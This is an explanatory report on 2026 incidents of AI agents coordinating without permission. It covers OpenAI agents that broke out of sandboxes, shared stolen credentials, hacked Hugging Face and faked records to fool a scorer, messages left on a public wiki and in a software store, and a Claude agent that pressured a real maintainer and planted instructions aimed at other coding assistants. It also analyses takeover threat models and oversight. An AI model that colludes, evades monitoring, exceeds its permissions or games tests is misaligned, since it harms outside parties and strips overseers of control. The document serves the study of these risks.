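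OpenAI also decided what the investigation could cover. It asked for an analysis of only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of its data came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the only answers to those questions come from OpenAI, which has an interest in them.

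The company could remove any nonpublic information, and it let the investigators quote only 30 of the more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report. They had to paraphrase the rest. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it considered the risk that such a report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings.

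Because the research model had been withdrawn, the investigators could not ask it why it acted as it did, or rerun the test with one feature changed to see whether the swarm formed again. All their claims about causes rest on the records of a single episode.

The investigators' largest problem was volume, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Having GPT-5.6 Sol read them cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. They caught the model making errors, such as leaving a large part of the data out of an early chart. Instances of the same model had also taken part in the attack, which adds to the worry that it might lie.

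METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed sympathy for the agents it was describing, though it found no lies. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second instance, asked to review the case, thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the agent had approval from the board.

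This bias affects some findings more than others. The investigators could count the agents and messages in the files with ordinary software, and Hugging Face separately confirmed the break-in. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is less secure, because it depends on a model's interpretation of their reasoning, and that model was lenient about such behaviour. OpenAI's researchers also found that agents rarely tried to hide, but their monitoring was unfinished when METR spoke to them.

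### Does the incident fit Drexler's conditions?

If collusion has to be secret, it is doubtful that this case counts, because the agents made little effort to hide the board from people. One reply in the discussion of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* was that agents trying to erase their own logs must also have wanted to keep the board secret, since it repeated what the logs contained. The definition used here does not require secrecy, so the case counts because the agents cooperated without approval, spoiled OpenAI's test and broke into another company.

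The July incident is also a test of Drexler's list of conditions that help or disrupt collusion. He had in mind systems that answer questions, so the list fits loosely, but each condition has a counterpart in the incident.

| Condition that helps collusion | What happened in July 2026 | Was it present? |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, but most were instances of one model | No by headcount; closer to yes if copies count as one actor |
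| The plot can succeed even if some refuse | One agent's discovery served all the others, and those that stayed out did not stop the attack | Yes |
| Similar actors | The agents had related models, the same kind of task and similar instructions, and none had the job of catching cheats | Yes |
| Any actor can communicate with any other | OpenAI intended no contact, but any agent that found the board could read it and post | Yes, once the board existed |
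| Repeated decisions, with actions that others can observe | Agents dealt with one another for days under lasting names, though they often could not check one another's claims | Mostly |
| All the actors know that these conditions hold | Agents soon learned that hundreds of others were working alongside them, but many details reached them late or wrong | Mostly |

Five of the six conditions were wholly or largely present, and the sixth depends on how copies are counted. Drexler's theory would therefore have predicted that these agents could collude, and the incident did not test any arrangement that he expects to resist collusion.

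Repeated dealings can't explain why some agents ended their own runs for the group, since those agents could expect nothing in return. They must have had another reason, such as their training or the belief that they had already failed. The last condition on the list is weaker than it looks, because hundreds of agents coordinated around a scorer that did not exist. This suggests that a shared belief can hold a group together even if it is false.

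Of the conditions that might disrupt collusion, OpenAI had tried to impose only limited communication, and the agents were exchanging messages less than a day after their runs began. The incident barely tested whether using different models would disrupt collusion. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in alongside the research model, and one of them reproduced the technique for running commands on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI had built both models and given them the same test. A better trial would have included some agents from another developer, assigned to find cheating and given a reliable way to contact a person who could stop the run.

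## What other groups of agents have coordinated without permission?

Agents made contact without permission in several cases in 2026 besides the July attack, and one of these involved a model from a company other than OpenAI. OpenAI has described the July attack as an outlier, which is still true of its scale, since nobody has reported another break-in as large.

The first known messages between OpenAI's agents date from two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the company's software store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, according to OpenAI, and later added requests of their own. OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the July attack while these notes were in the store, so the model may have learned to leave messages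 for other agents there.

### Test answers on a German wiki

In late August, researchers searched the public internet for traces of unauthorised agents. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had been edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the posts on collusion.wiki on 4 September.

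The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then about 43 minutes with nothing to answer, and then only about 65 seconds for a question. An answer that another agent had already found was valuable when there was so little time. OpenAI's settings allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it, but the agents found a way to post anyway.

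The agents at first posted lists of useful links, starting on 24 May. On 16 June activity jumped, and agents began to message one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. They also tried to predict which questions they would get next, and some posed as the site's moderators. On 20 June one agent posted a way around its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that the method had worked.

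The wiki's real moderator was meanwhile deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. One agent noticed this on 19 June and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Unlike the July agents, which worked mostly against an automated scorer that did not exist, this agent was working against a person who was trying to clean up the site. The step was trivial and the backup was as public as everything else on the wiki, but the incident shows that agents may try to protect their channel when somebody starts to close it.

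The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but strong. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, and much of the traffic came through Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, as tbreak reports. Anyone can choose a name or rent space on Azure, but the timing is stronger evidence. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped on 22 June. They returned only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

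Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. They posted under 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an average of about five posts per name. But one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one. The researchers also don't know whether the tasks were for training or testing. They could see what the agents shared, but they have to guess why the agents shared it because they had no access to the agents' chains of thought.

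Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators found traces of the same group on more than ten sites besides the wiki. One investigator counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. Many of the investigators linked the sites by matching identical text or usernames, or by looking for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Reuters could not verify every site. Its reporters described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, though the wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up.

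Von Arx and colleagues think this group was probably separate from the one that used OpenAI's software store. If so, at least two unauthorised networks of OpenAI agents were running in the same weeks over different channels, which makes it hard to blame the July board on one badly configured program. The two cases are still not independent evidence, because both groups came from one company and may have had similar training. OpenAI suspects that its training in teamwork taught agents to look for one another.

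### Keys left for later agents

The July agents left behind keys that later agents used against OpenAI's own systems. The company's technical report describes two events on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the attackers out. In one test, agents took full control of the machine their sandbox ran on and moved into connected systems. In a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found the old keys, along with code for using them, and regained administrator access to the software store. That model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but its later training differed.

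Axios reported that OpenAI's agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Such credentials would be very useful to agents that wanted to take control. But the tool still worked well enough to raise the alarm that day.

Agents had been attacking OpenAI's systems for some time by then. From 9 July, agents in several test runs contributed to an attempt to replace a trusted piece of test software with an agent-controlled version. The replacement reached the store, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine had run it. SC Media, reporting on a talk by OpenAI's researchers, dates the attack on the company's infrastructure to 8–19 July.

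This is the least documented of the OpenAI cases. The company has not published how many agents took part on 19 July or what they were thinking, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover it. It is therefore unclear if the agents that used the old keys were colluding with anybody, since an agent can pick up a key without having agreed to anything with the agent that left it. The difference may not matter much to a defender, because what the first group built was still useful after its members had stopped. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

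### Claude agents in a British test

A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, found a similar problem with an Anthropic model. UK AISI was running a hacking challenge in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The agents had access to the open internet, and UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

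One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent was an instance of Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately published its own login. The group was probably small. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and most of those actions came from a single agent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

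That agent's most serious act was an attack on real people. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The fake people might have looked to the maintainer like a group working together, but one agent controlled all the accounts. The agent also hid instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants into helping, which is manipulation, not collusion.

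Like OpenAI's test in July, this one had faults. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it had to go out of bounds to succeed. But UK AISI says that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Fixing faulty tasks would therefore help, but probably wouldn't prevent all the misbehavior.

In October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The team replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits.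 Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two of OpenAI's, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The agents in these experiments acted alone, but the results are still relevant to collusion. A developer can't learn whether an agent would join a group's misconduct just by asking it. And if models from rival companies are willing to cause the same kinds of harm, mixing them may produce fewer objectors than Drexler assumes in his argument for variety.

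Serious incidents still seem to be very rare per run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, not including the UK test. The search found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, all already known, and nothing else as serious. Of those transcripts, 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to be examined more closely, so the rate among them is about one in 2.3 million. The search was not designed to find collusion and could have missed agents that quietly swapped answers.

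### Moltbook

The most famous group of agents, on the discussion site Moltbook, turned out to be largely the work of people. The site, where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there had founded a religion about crustaceans, declared humanity obsolete in manifestos and apparently begun to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

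Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this the agents did by themselves. Security researchers had already discovered that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post under any agent's name. Li made use of the regular intervals at which OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, wakes them. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while a person telling it to post will make its timing less regular.

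Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps that average four hours score 0.3 if their standard deviation is 1.2 hours, and 2 if it is eight hours. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had made the site famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

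Irregular posting is an imperfect sign of human involvement, since an agent might post irregularly because it finds some discussions more relevant than others. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above their usual share. This shows that the irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' settings shape what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, so regular timing doesn't prove independence either.

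*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with Li's evidence. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is more careful and notes that its author could not verify that agents wrote all the content.

Even the agents that seemed autonomous hardly worked together. They rarely returned one another's comments, and nearly 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further conversation. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week and then fell to less than a tenth of that, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), a laboratory study from the same month, found that six OpenClaw agents very rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, although unsafe practices did spread between agents.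 February's models were weaker than July's, so their passivity is weak evidence of what agents on such a site would do now.

Moltbook belongs in the comparison because it put a huge number of agents in contact, and they did not form anything like the July swarm. They had no shared obstacle to get around, and their talking to each other was not collusion, because their owners had sent them there to do it.

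### What the cases have in common

| Case | Developer | Number of agents | Same or different models | Aim | Who noticed, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in the software store, May | OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Missing files and help with tasks | An OpenAI team, after about two weeks |
| German wiki, May to July | Almost certainly OpenAI | Unknown; 3,700 names | Unknown | Answers to timed questions | The wiki's moderator by 19 June; OpenAI apparently after four weeks; outside researchers after three months |
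| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | Two models from one company | Getting past an imagined scorer | Hugging Face shut them out after two days; OpenAI recognised its agents' role 12 days after the board began |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | OpenAI | Not published | At least one new model, using keys left by earlier agents | Probably a hacking test | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day |
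| GitHub offers, July | Anthropic (tested by UK AISI) | Probably a handful | Mythos 5, as far as is known | Solving a hacking challenge | UK AISI's security team, within three days |
| Moltbook, from January | Various | About 124,000 active a week at the peak | Different models, chosen by owners | Mostly whatever owners wanted | Public from the start; human involvement exposed within days |

In every case except Moltbook, the agents seem to have been trying to get help with their current task. They left text or files in a place that nobody had considered a way to send messages. OpenAI's agents went from asking for a file in May to breaking into another company in July, but there is no sign that their aims grew in the same way. Anderson expects that clearing out swarms will leave the more persistent ones behind, and notes that agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI removed it. However,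 those agents were in new runs with new tasks, so a habit of sharing had survived rather than a common goal.

Agents on the wiki posted regular signals to find out when they would be terminated. This might suggest a wish to survive, but they were working under time pressure, and knowing when a run would end could simply have helped them plan their answers.

People often discovered these groups by accident. Unusual data transfers set off UK AISI's alarm, and odd requests to OpenAI's cloud systems set off its alarm on 19 July. Neither alarm was designed to detect agents helping one another. The known cases are therefore likely to be those that involved conspicuous activity or left messages in public. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

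There is no published case of agents from different companies colluding against people, or of a group pursuing an aim that outlasted its members' tasks. The British test came close to giving agents from different companies an opportunity to collude. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35 of the 122 attempts at the challenge, and the Mythos 5 agent had addressed its offer to any agent working on that challenge. UK AISI recorded only two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run, and iTnews describes that model as building its own attack infrastructure. There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol took up the offer, but nobody has published whether it saw the offer.

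## How likely is collusion that aims at takeover?

None of the groups that became known in 2026 tried to take power from people. The July agents broke into another company, faked records and gave up their own runs for one another, but they did nearly all of this to pass a test. The likelihood of a takeover therefore depends on whether agents that collude for small aims would come to pursue larger ones, and on how much harm they could do while pursuing only small ones.

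### From a passing mark to power

Many arguments that AI systems would seek power rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final aims would want the same means, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. On a small scale, the July agents did this when they sought logins, internet access and administrator rights because these might help them pass.

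*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for fearing power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. A weak version is easier to accept but doesn't lead to takeover. A burglar who wants one painting has a reason to steal the door key, but no reason to seize the city's police force. The July agents behaved more like this burglar, since they lost interest in Hugging Face partly because the stolen material revealed so little about the scorer.

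A wish for high scores could still lead agents to try to take control. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how motives centred on doing well in training and tests, which it calls "fitness-seeking", might lead to people losing power. An agent that wants a high score has some reason to control whatever decides the score. If people could lower the score later, an agent that wanted to keep it for good might want to control them too. Redwood calls its analysis speculative, and nobody has shown that the July agents cared about their scores after their runs ended.

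A commenter on Redwood Research's blog accepted that score-seeking could coherently lead to takeover but denied that the July attack had established this. The commenter argued that the public evidence showed extreme pursuit of a goal during one test, but not a lasting aim or a durable drive for power, and that even "score-seeking" was inferred from behaviour.

The same reader pointed out that agents had also overstepped on tasks unrelated to hacking. One model was working on a harmless programming problem, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted publicly on GitHub. The willingness to use forbidden means is therefore not limited to hacking tests, but the aim here was even smaller than in July.

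### Would a swarm's aims grow?

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. He divides the argument into formation, drift and selection, and credits its core to a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk of takeover from swarms.

An agent with an ambitious aim is more likely to look for allies than one with a modest aim, because it needs more computing power, intelligence and access and is less likely to succeed by itself. Anderson expects this effect to strengthen as models improve, because capable agents will complete ordinary tasks alone and get stuck mainly on ambitious ones.

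The July agents looked for one another after getting stuck, as this account predicts. But Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the overwhelming majority of agents on the board had impossible tasks, though some with solvable tasks joined too. Most were therefore stuck for a reason unrelated to ambition.

Repairing impossible tasks makes swarms smaller and rarer, but the swarms that remain may be worse because a larger share of their members are ambitious. In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 agents, of which 1,000 have small but impossible tasks and ten have picked up an ambitious aim that nobody intended. If half of the 1,000 and nine of the ten look for allies, the resulting swarm has 509 members, and fewer than 2% are ambitious. If the company then repairs 99% of the impossible tasks, only five of the agents with small tasks still look for allies, so nine of the 14 members are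 ambitious.

Drift could occur inside a swarm if agents occasionally acquire new aims. An agent with a more ambitious aim would want more influence and try harder to convert others. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and he is unsure whether ambitious aims would still spread better if every aim had the same number of advocates.

The doubt matters because an idea's spread depends on both how many agents hear it and what share of them adopt it. Suppose each agent with a modest idea tells three others and half adopt it. Each agent then persuades 1.5 others on average. An agent with an ambitious idea might tell 20 others, but if only 5% adopt it, it persuades just one on average. In July, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and most of those who joined thought it would help with their own tasks. A proposal to seize power would have offered them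 little before their runs ended.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, describes the swarm as able to "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The agents did move from looking for the flag to hiding how they had found it, and then to breaking into a company that might hold information about the scorer. But each change served the original aim, and Anderson acknowledges that the swarm stayed focused on an unambitious goal. He calls the incident mixed evidence for his argument.

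Agents might also come to identify with a group. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests a feedback loop in which an agent that sees itself as part of a swarm writes messages that lead others to see themselves the same way. This could make agents more willing to follow the group's decisions, but it would not by itself make the group's goals more ambitious. For example, if a swarm's goal were to pass a test, more loyal members would still be pursuing that goal.

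The July swarm had only days to drift, and its members lost their context when they stopped. Agents with long-term memory would have longer. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that starts out aligned could become a consistent schemer through changes to its memories. But training puts a model under much stronger selection than a few weeks of shared notes do, so if training has not produced a desire for power, notes seem unlikely to. This argument is less reassuring if a developer works hard to remove such desires during training but does nothing about them afterwards.

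Selection favors swarms that are harder to find or quicker to rebuild, because those remain after a company removes the swarms it notices or accidentally deletes a message board. Suppose there are 99 conspicuous swarms and one covert swarm, and each sweep has a 90% chance of removing each conspicuous swarm but only a 50% chance of removing the covert one. After three sweeps, a surviving swarm is more likely to be covert than conspicuous. But the expected number of survivors has fallen from 100 to about 0.2, so selection is dangerous mainly if swarms can grow back between sweeps.

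Anderson infers that the survivors will be more covert and persistent, "and thus more ambitious". The last step is weak, because a modest habit can persist too. According to Cotra, the first group had put altered versions of their targets into OpenAI's software store, but Cotra did not see them get the test to use these in place of the real ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different model built on that work and seem to have succeeded, but their aim was no more ambitious than the first group's.

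Selection could also work through training. Developers will almost certainly train later models on text that includes accounts of the swarm, and some OpenAI models interacted with the swarm while still in training. Anderson doesn't expect a large effect from one incident, but thinks repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency to form swarms from one generation of models to the next.

Training may produce ambition more directly than anything that happens inside a swarm. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and taught it to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. When Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson would find the July swarm less worrying if it arose mainly from training in teamwork than if models had learned swarming as a general strategy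 for getting results. Developers may not know how to remove a general strategy, whereas they can remove a particular kind of training.

### A sudden turn without scheming

Many agents could also turn on people at once without any of them having held a lasting ambition, if they all reacted the same way to a situation their developer had not tested. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only when it is clearly working in the real world, where it has more computing power to gain and more people to influence. If so, its good behaviour in a closed test would be genuine, and an auditor would have no hidden aim to find.

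Suppose a model turns against its operators in one working environment out of 10,000. A developer that tests it in 1,000 environments has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer then deploys 5,000 agents. If each has its own environment, the expected number that turn is 0.5, so there will usually be none or one. If all 5,000 share one environment, such as a codebase, the expected number is still 0.5, but only because there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them turn together. Most tests measure an average rate of misbehaviour, which would not distinguish the two cases.

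Redwood thinks this danger could arise at a lower level of ability than scheming, because the agents don't have to hide anything through most of their training and testing. As a mild precedent, it cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood treats this as a trait that spread while the model was in use. Grok had no evident plan, so the case is evidence that a trait can spread this way, but not that a wish for power would.

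Agents that turned without planning to would have prepared nothing and wouldn't have chosen the moment, so most of their attempts might come at bad times and fail. Redwood doubts that this is much protection, because a misaligned agent with no good opportunity may not try at all, so the attempts could cluster where success is possible. Anderson recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever turns the agents is less likely to turn the monitor.

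### What "more than halfway" could mean

Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion from the July attack. In a blog post published the week the investigation came out, Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would start with control of the AI company. In those reward hacks, a model got a high score by means its designers had not intended. Typically, a single agent edited the tests that checked its work or opened a file of answers.

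The comparison covers how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their misaligned aims were, and how much they deceived. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, which might lead to a takeover. The post's six-month estimate was only for agents becoming able to set up such a deployment, though some readers took it as a forecast of takeover.

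There is no agreed scale for measuring how close agents are to a takeover, and the choice of scale changes the answer. The number of agents is the easiest part to measure, and it went from one to about 1,200. If a takeover needed 100,000 agents, July would be 1.2% of the way there on a linear scale, but 62% on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as an equal step. If a takeover needed ten million agents, the logarithmic figure would fall to 44%.

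Nobody has a comparable count for ambition or deception, and an average across the four would be misleading. A swarm that was 90% of the way on three and 10% on ambition would average 70%, yet it might never attempt a takeover. The July swarm had moved least on ambition, but it had moved further on deception than people first thought. Platformer, a technology newsletter, had believed that the agents wanted an answer key, and corrected this after the investigation showed that they already had the answers and were trying to fool a scorer.

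Cotra's judgement makes more sense as a claim that one more jump as large as the last could give agents a motive to seek lasting control. There is evidence for the trend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. But some of the last jump came from circumstances rather than the models' inclinations. OpenAI had given its agents broken tasks, unusually large budgets and a store that happened to link them, and had left its monitoring off. An equally willing agent in February could not have joined a group of 1,200 without a way to reach the others.

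Being halfway in this sense does not mean a takeover has a 50% chance of happening, because the remaining distance could be much harder to cover, or developers could stop the trend.

### The sceptics' case

Rao, a technology writer, describes two opposed readings of the July attack. In one, hundreds of agents founded an early machine civilisation and passed on a primitive culture to their successors. In the other, the attack was an ordinary security failure caused by a leaky sandbox, exposed credentials, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test.

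Newport, a computer scientist, argues in detail for something close to the second reading. He describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action. If a company chains together thousands of these prompts and automatically executes every answer, small deviations can build up until the program is pursuing a garbled version of the original goal. Newport compares this to a long game of telephone. He also stresses that the vast majority of AI systems that perform at or above human level are predictable and raise no such concerns. He attributes the problem to one design, which companies have chosen to connect to powerful tools and run without supervision.

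Newport also distrusts the agents' written reasoning. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons are sometimes plausible but unrelated to how it reached its answer. Other research suggests that a model is more likely to produce stories of AI running amok when its prompt mentions that it is an AI, because its training data contains many such stories. The July agents' talk of sacrifice and "permadeath" might come more from fiction than from anything like loyalty.

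Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by Glyn Moody, objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues, including who is responsible. Saying an agent "went rogue" draws attention away from the company that trained it to persist, gave it an impossible task and turned off the safeguards. Moody doesn't treat the incidents as harmless, though, and the article also covers researchers' calls to slow AI development.

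The sceptics are right that the agents' behaviour can be explained without malice or a wish for freedom. OpenAI had trained the main research model to be persistent and work in a team, and it did both. It is less accurate to say that the agents were simply pursuing their assigned score, because they broke the rules for earning it. Their instructions ruled out getting the flag by other means, and some of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

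Newport also corrected part of his account. He first described a swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one main program hands parts of its job to others, but on 1 September he added that OpenAI seemed to have run many hundreds of independent programs at once. He still thought their communication was somewhat expected, because the model had reportedly been tuned towards cooperation, though he had called the messages between unrelated programs the most unexpected part of the incident.

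One of Newport's readers replied that the agents had not produced garbled nonsense, since they chose a few technical goals and pursued them intelligently. Another defended the claim that agents "believe" things, because such descriptions lead to testable predictions. For example, the agents would probably not have done much of what they did if they had not believed that a scorer would check how they got their answers. Newport's doubts about written reasoning apply more to the agents' motives than to their actions, which left traces on other companies' computers.

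If the sceptics are right, the incidents give little reason to expect a patient conspiracy. That is less reassuring about a sudden turn, which requires no lasting aim. Newport himself says that long-running agents with powerful tools will predictably do things nobody intended. He wants companies to stop such experiments and regulators to impose strict liability for the damage, but companies are running more agents.

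### What the published estimates cover

Anthropic has published a series of ratings of the danger from its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that misaligned models, acting autonomously, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025.

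By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on ai.rud.is about the security implications of Anthropic's report. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. Its report covers February to 15 July 2026, a period that ended before Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in the British test. Anderson finds Anthropic's ratings of present risk broadly reasonable but believes the company underestimates the chance of very widespread correlated failures.

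METR reviewed the August rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models improve. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

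METR's spring assessment of rogue deployments covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, according to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). METR left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so a good result would not have applied to every route to takeover.

Redwood's post on deployment-time spread comes closest to estimating how likely many agents are to become misaligned together. Redwood considers spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI, but "still quite unlikely" with the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic discusses what limits the spread of complex plans and context-dependent misalignment in a section of a risk report. Redwood found this analysis largely good but noted that the report's overall assessment did not refer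 to it. Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta did not discuss this kind of spread in comparable documents for then-recent models.

Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports estimates of the risk from misaligned AI in general, which includes a single system acting alone as well as collusion. In an informal 2021 survey about serious risks from misalignment, AI safety researchers gave chances ranging from below 5% to above 95%, with answers everywhere in between. The article also reports that Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, has put the chance of serious harm above 25%.

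| Estimate | What it is about | Period | Many agents? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Not specifically | Very low, but not negligible |
| Anthropic's August rating, as reported by ai.rud.is | Catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings | February to mid-July 2026 | Only as part of the whole | Low |
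| METR's October review | The same risk | As of July 2026 | Only as part of the whole | Probably low, mainly because of limited ability |
| METR's spring assessment, as reported by URIBurner | Ability to start a rogue deployment | February to March 2026 | Yes | Plausible for small deployments, not for robust ones |
| Redwood Research | Hostile aims that spread among agents in use | Models of the time | Yes | Quite unlikely, but rising |
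| Cotra | Ability to set up a lasting, hidden deployment | Within six months of August 2026 | Yes | Likely |
| 2021 survey, as reported by Transformer | Serious risks from misalignment | No end date | No | From below 5% to above 95% |

Anthropic and METR judged the chance of catastrophe from models that existed by July, while Cotra forecast what later models would be able to do, so their answers conflict less than they seem to. A low risk in July is compatible with a much higher one a year later. None of the estimates gives the probability that a group of agents will collude to take control, and multiplying them together would not produce it, because they concern different events.

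The evidence suggests that collusion aimed at takeover is unlikely with the models of mid-2026. The swarms that people found had modest aims, and METR doubted that the models could have caused a catastrophe. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate for the next few years, because the next round of training could change both the models' aims and their capabilities.

### How the estimates depend on oversight

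The chance that agents take control is the product of three chances: that they try, that they are able to succeed if nobody intervenes, and that nobody stops them in time. To use invented figures, if these are 20%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If better models raise the second figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. If the company also improves its oversight, so that an attempt escapes it only 5% of the time, the risk falls to 0.5%. The example shows why METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters, since a company with poor oversight can still report a low risk while its agents' ability is low.

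Oversight also affects whether agents try to collude. An agent that expects people to stop it has less reason to join a plot, and one that cannot reach other agents may never hear of it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the July attack, the instructions and software from its coding product cut attacks on outside systems by more than 99%. This suggests that ordinary safeguards can prevent most similar attacks. However, those agents were not trying to defeat the safeguards to gain power, so the figure may not apply to agents that are.

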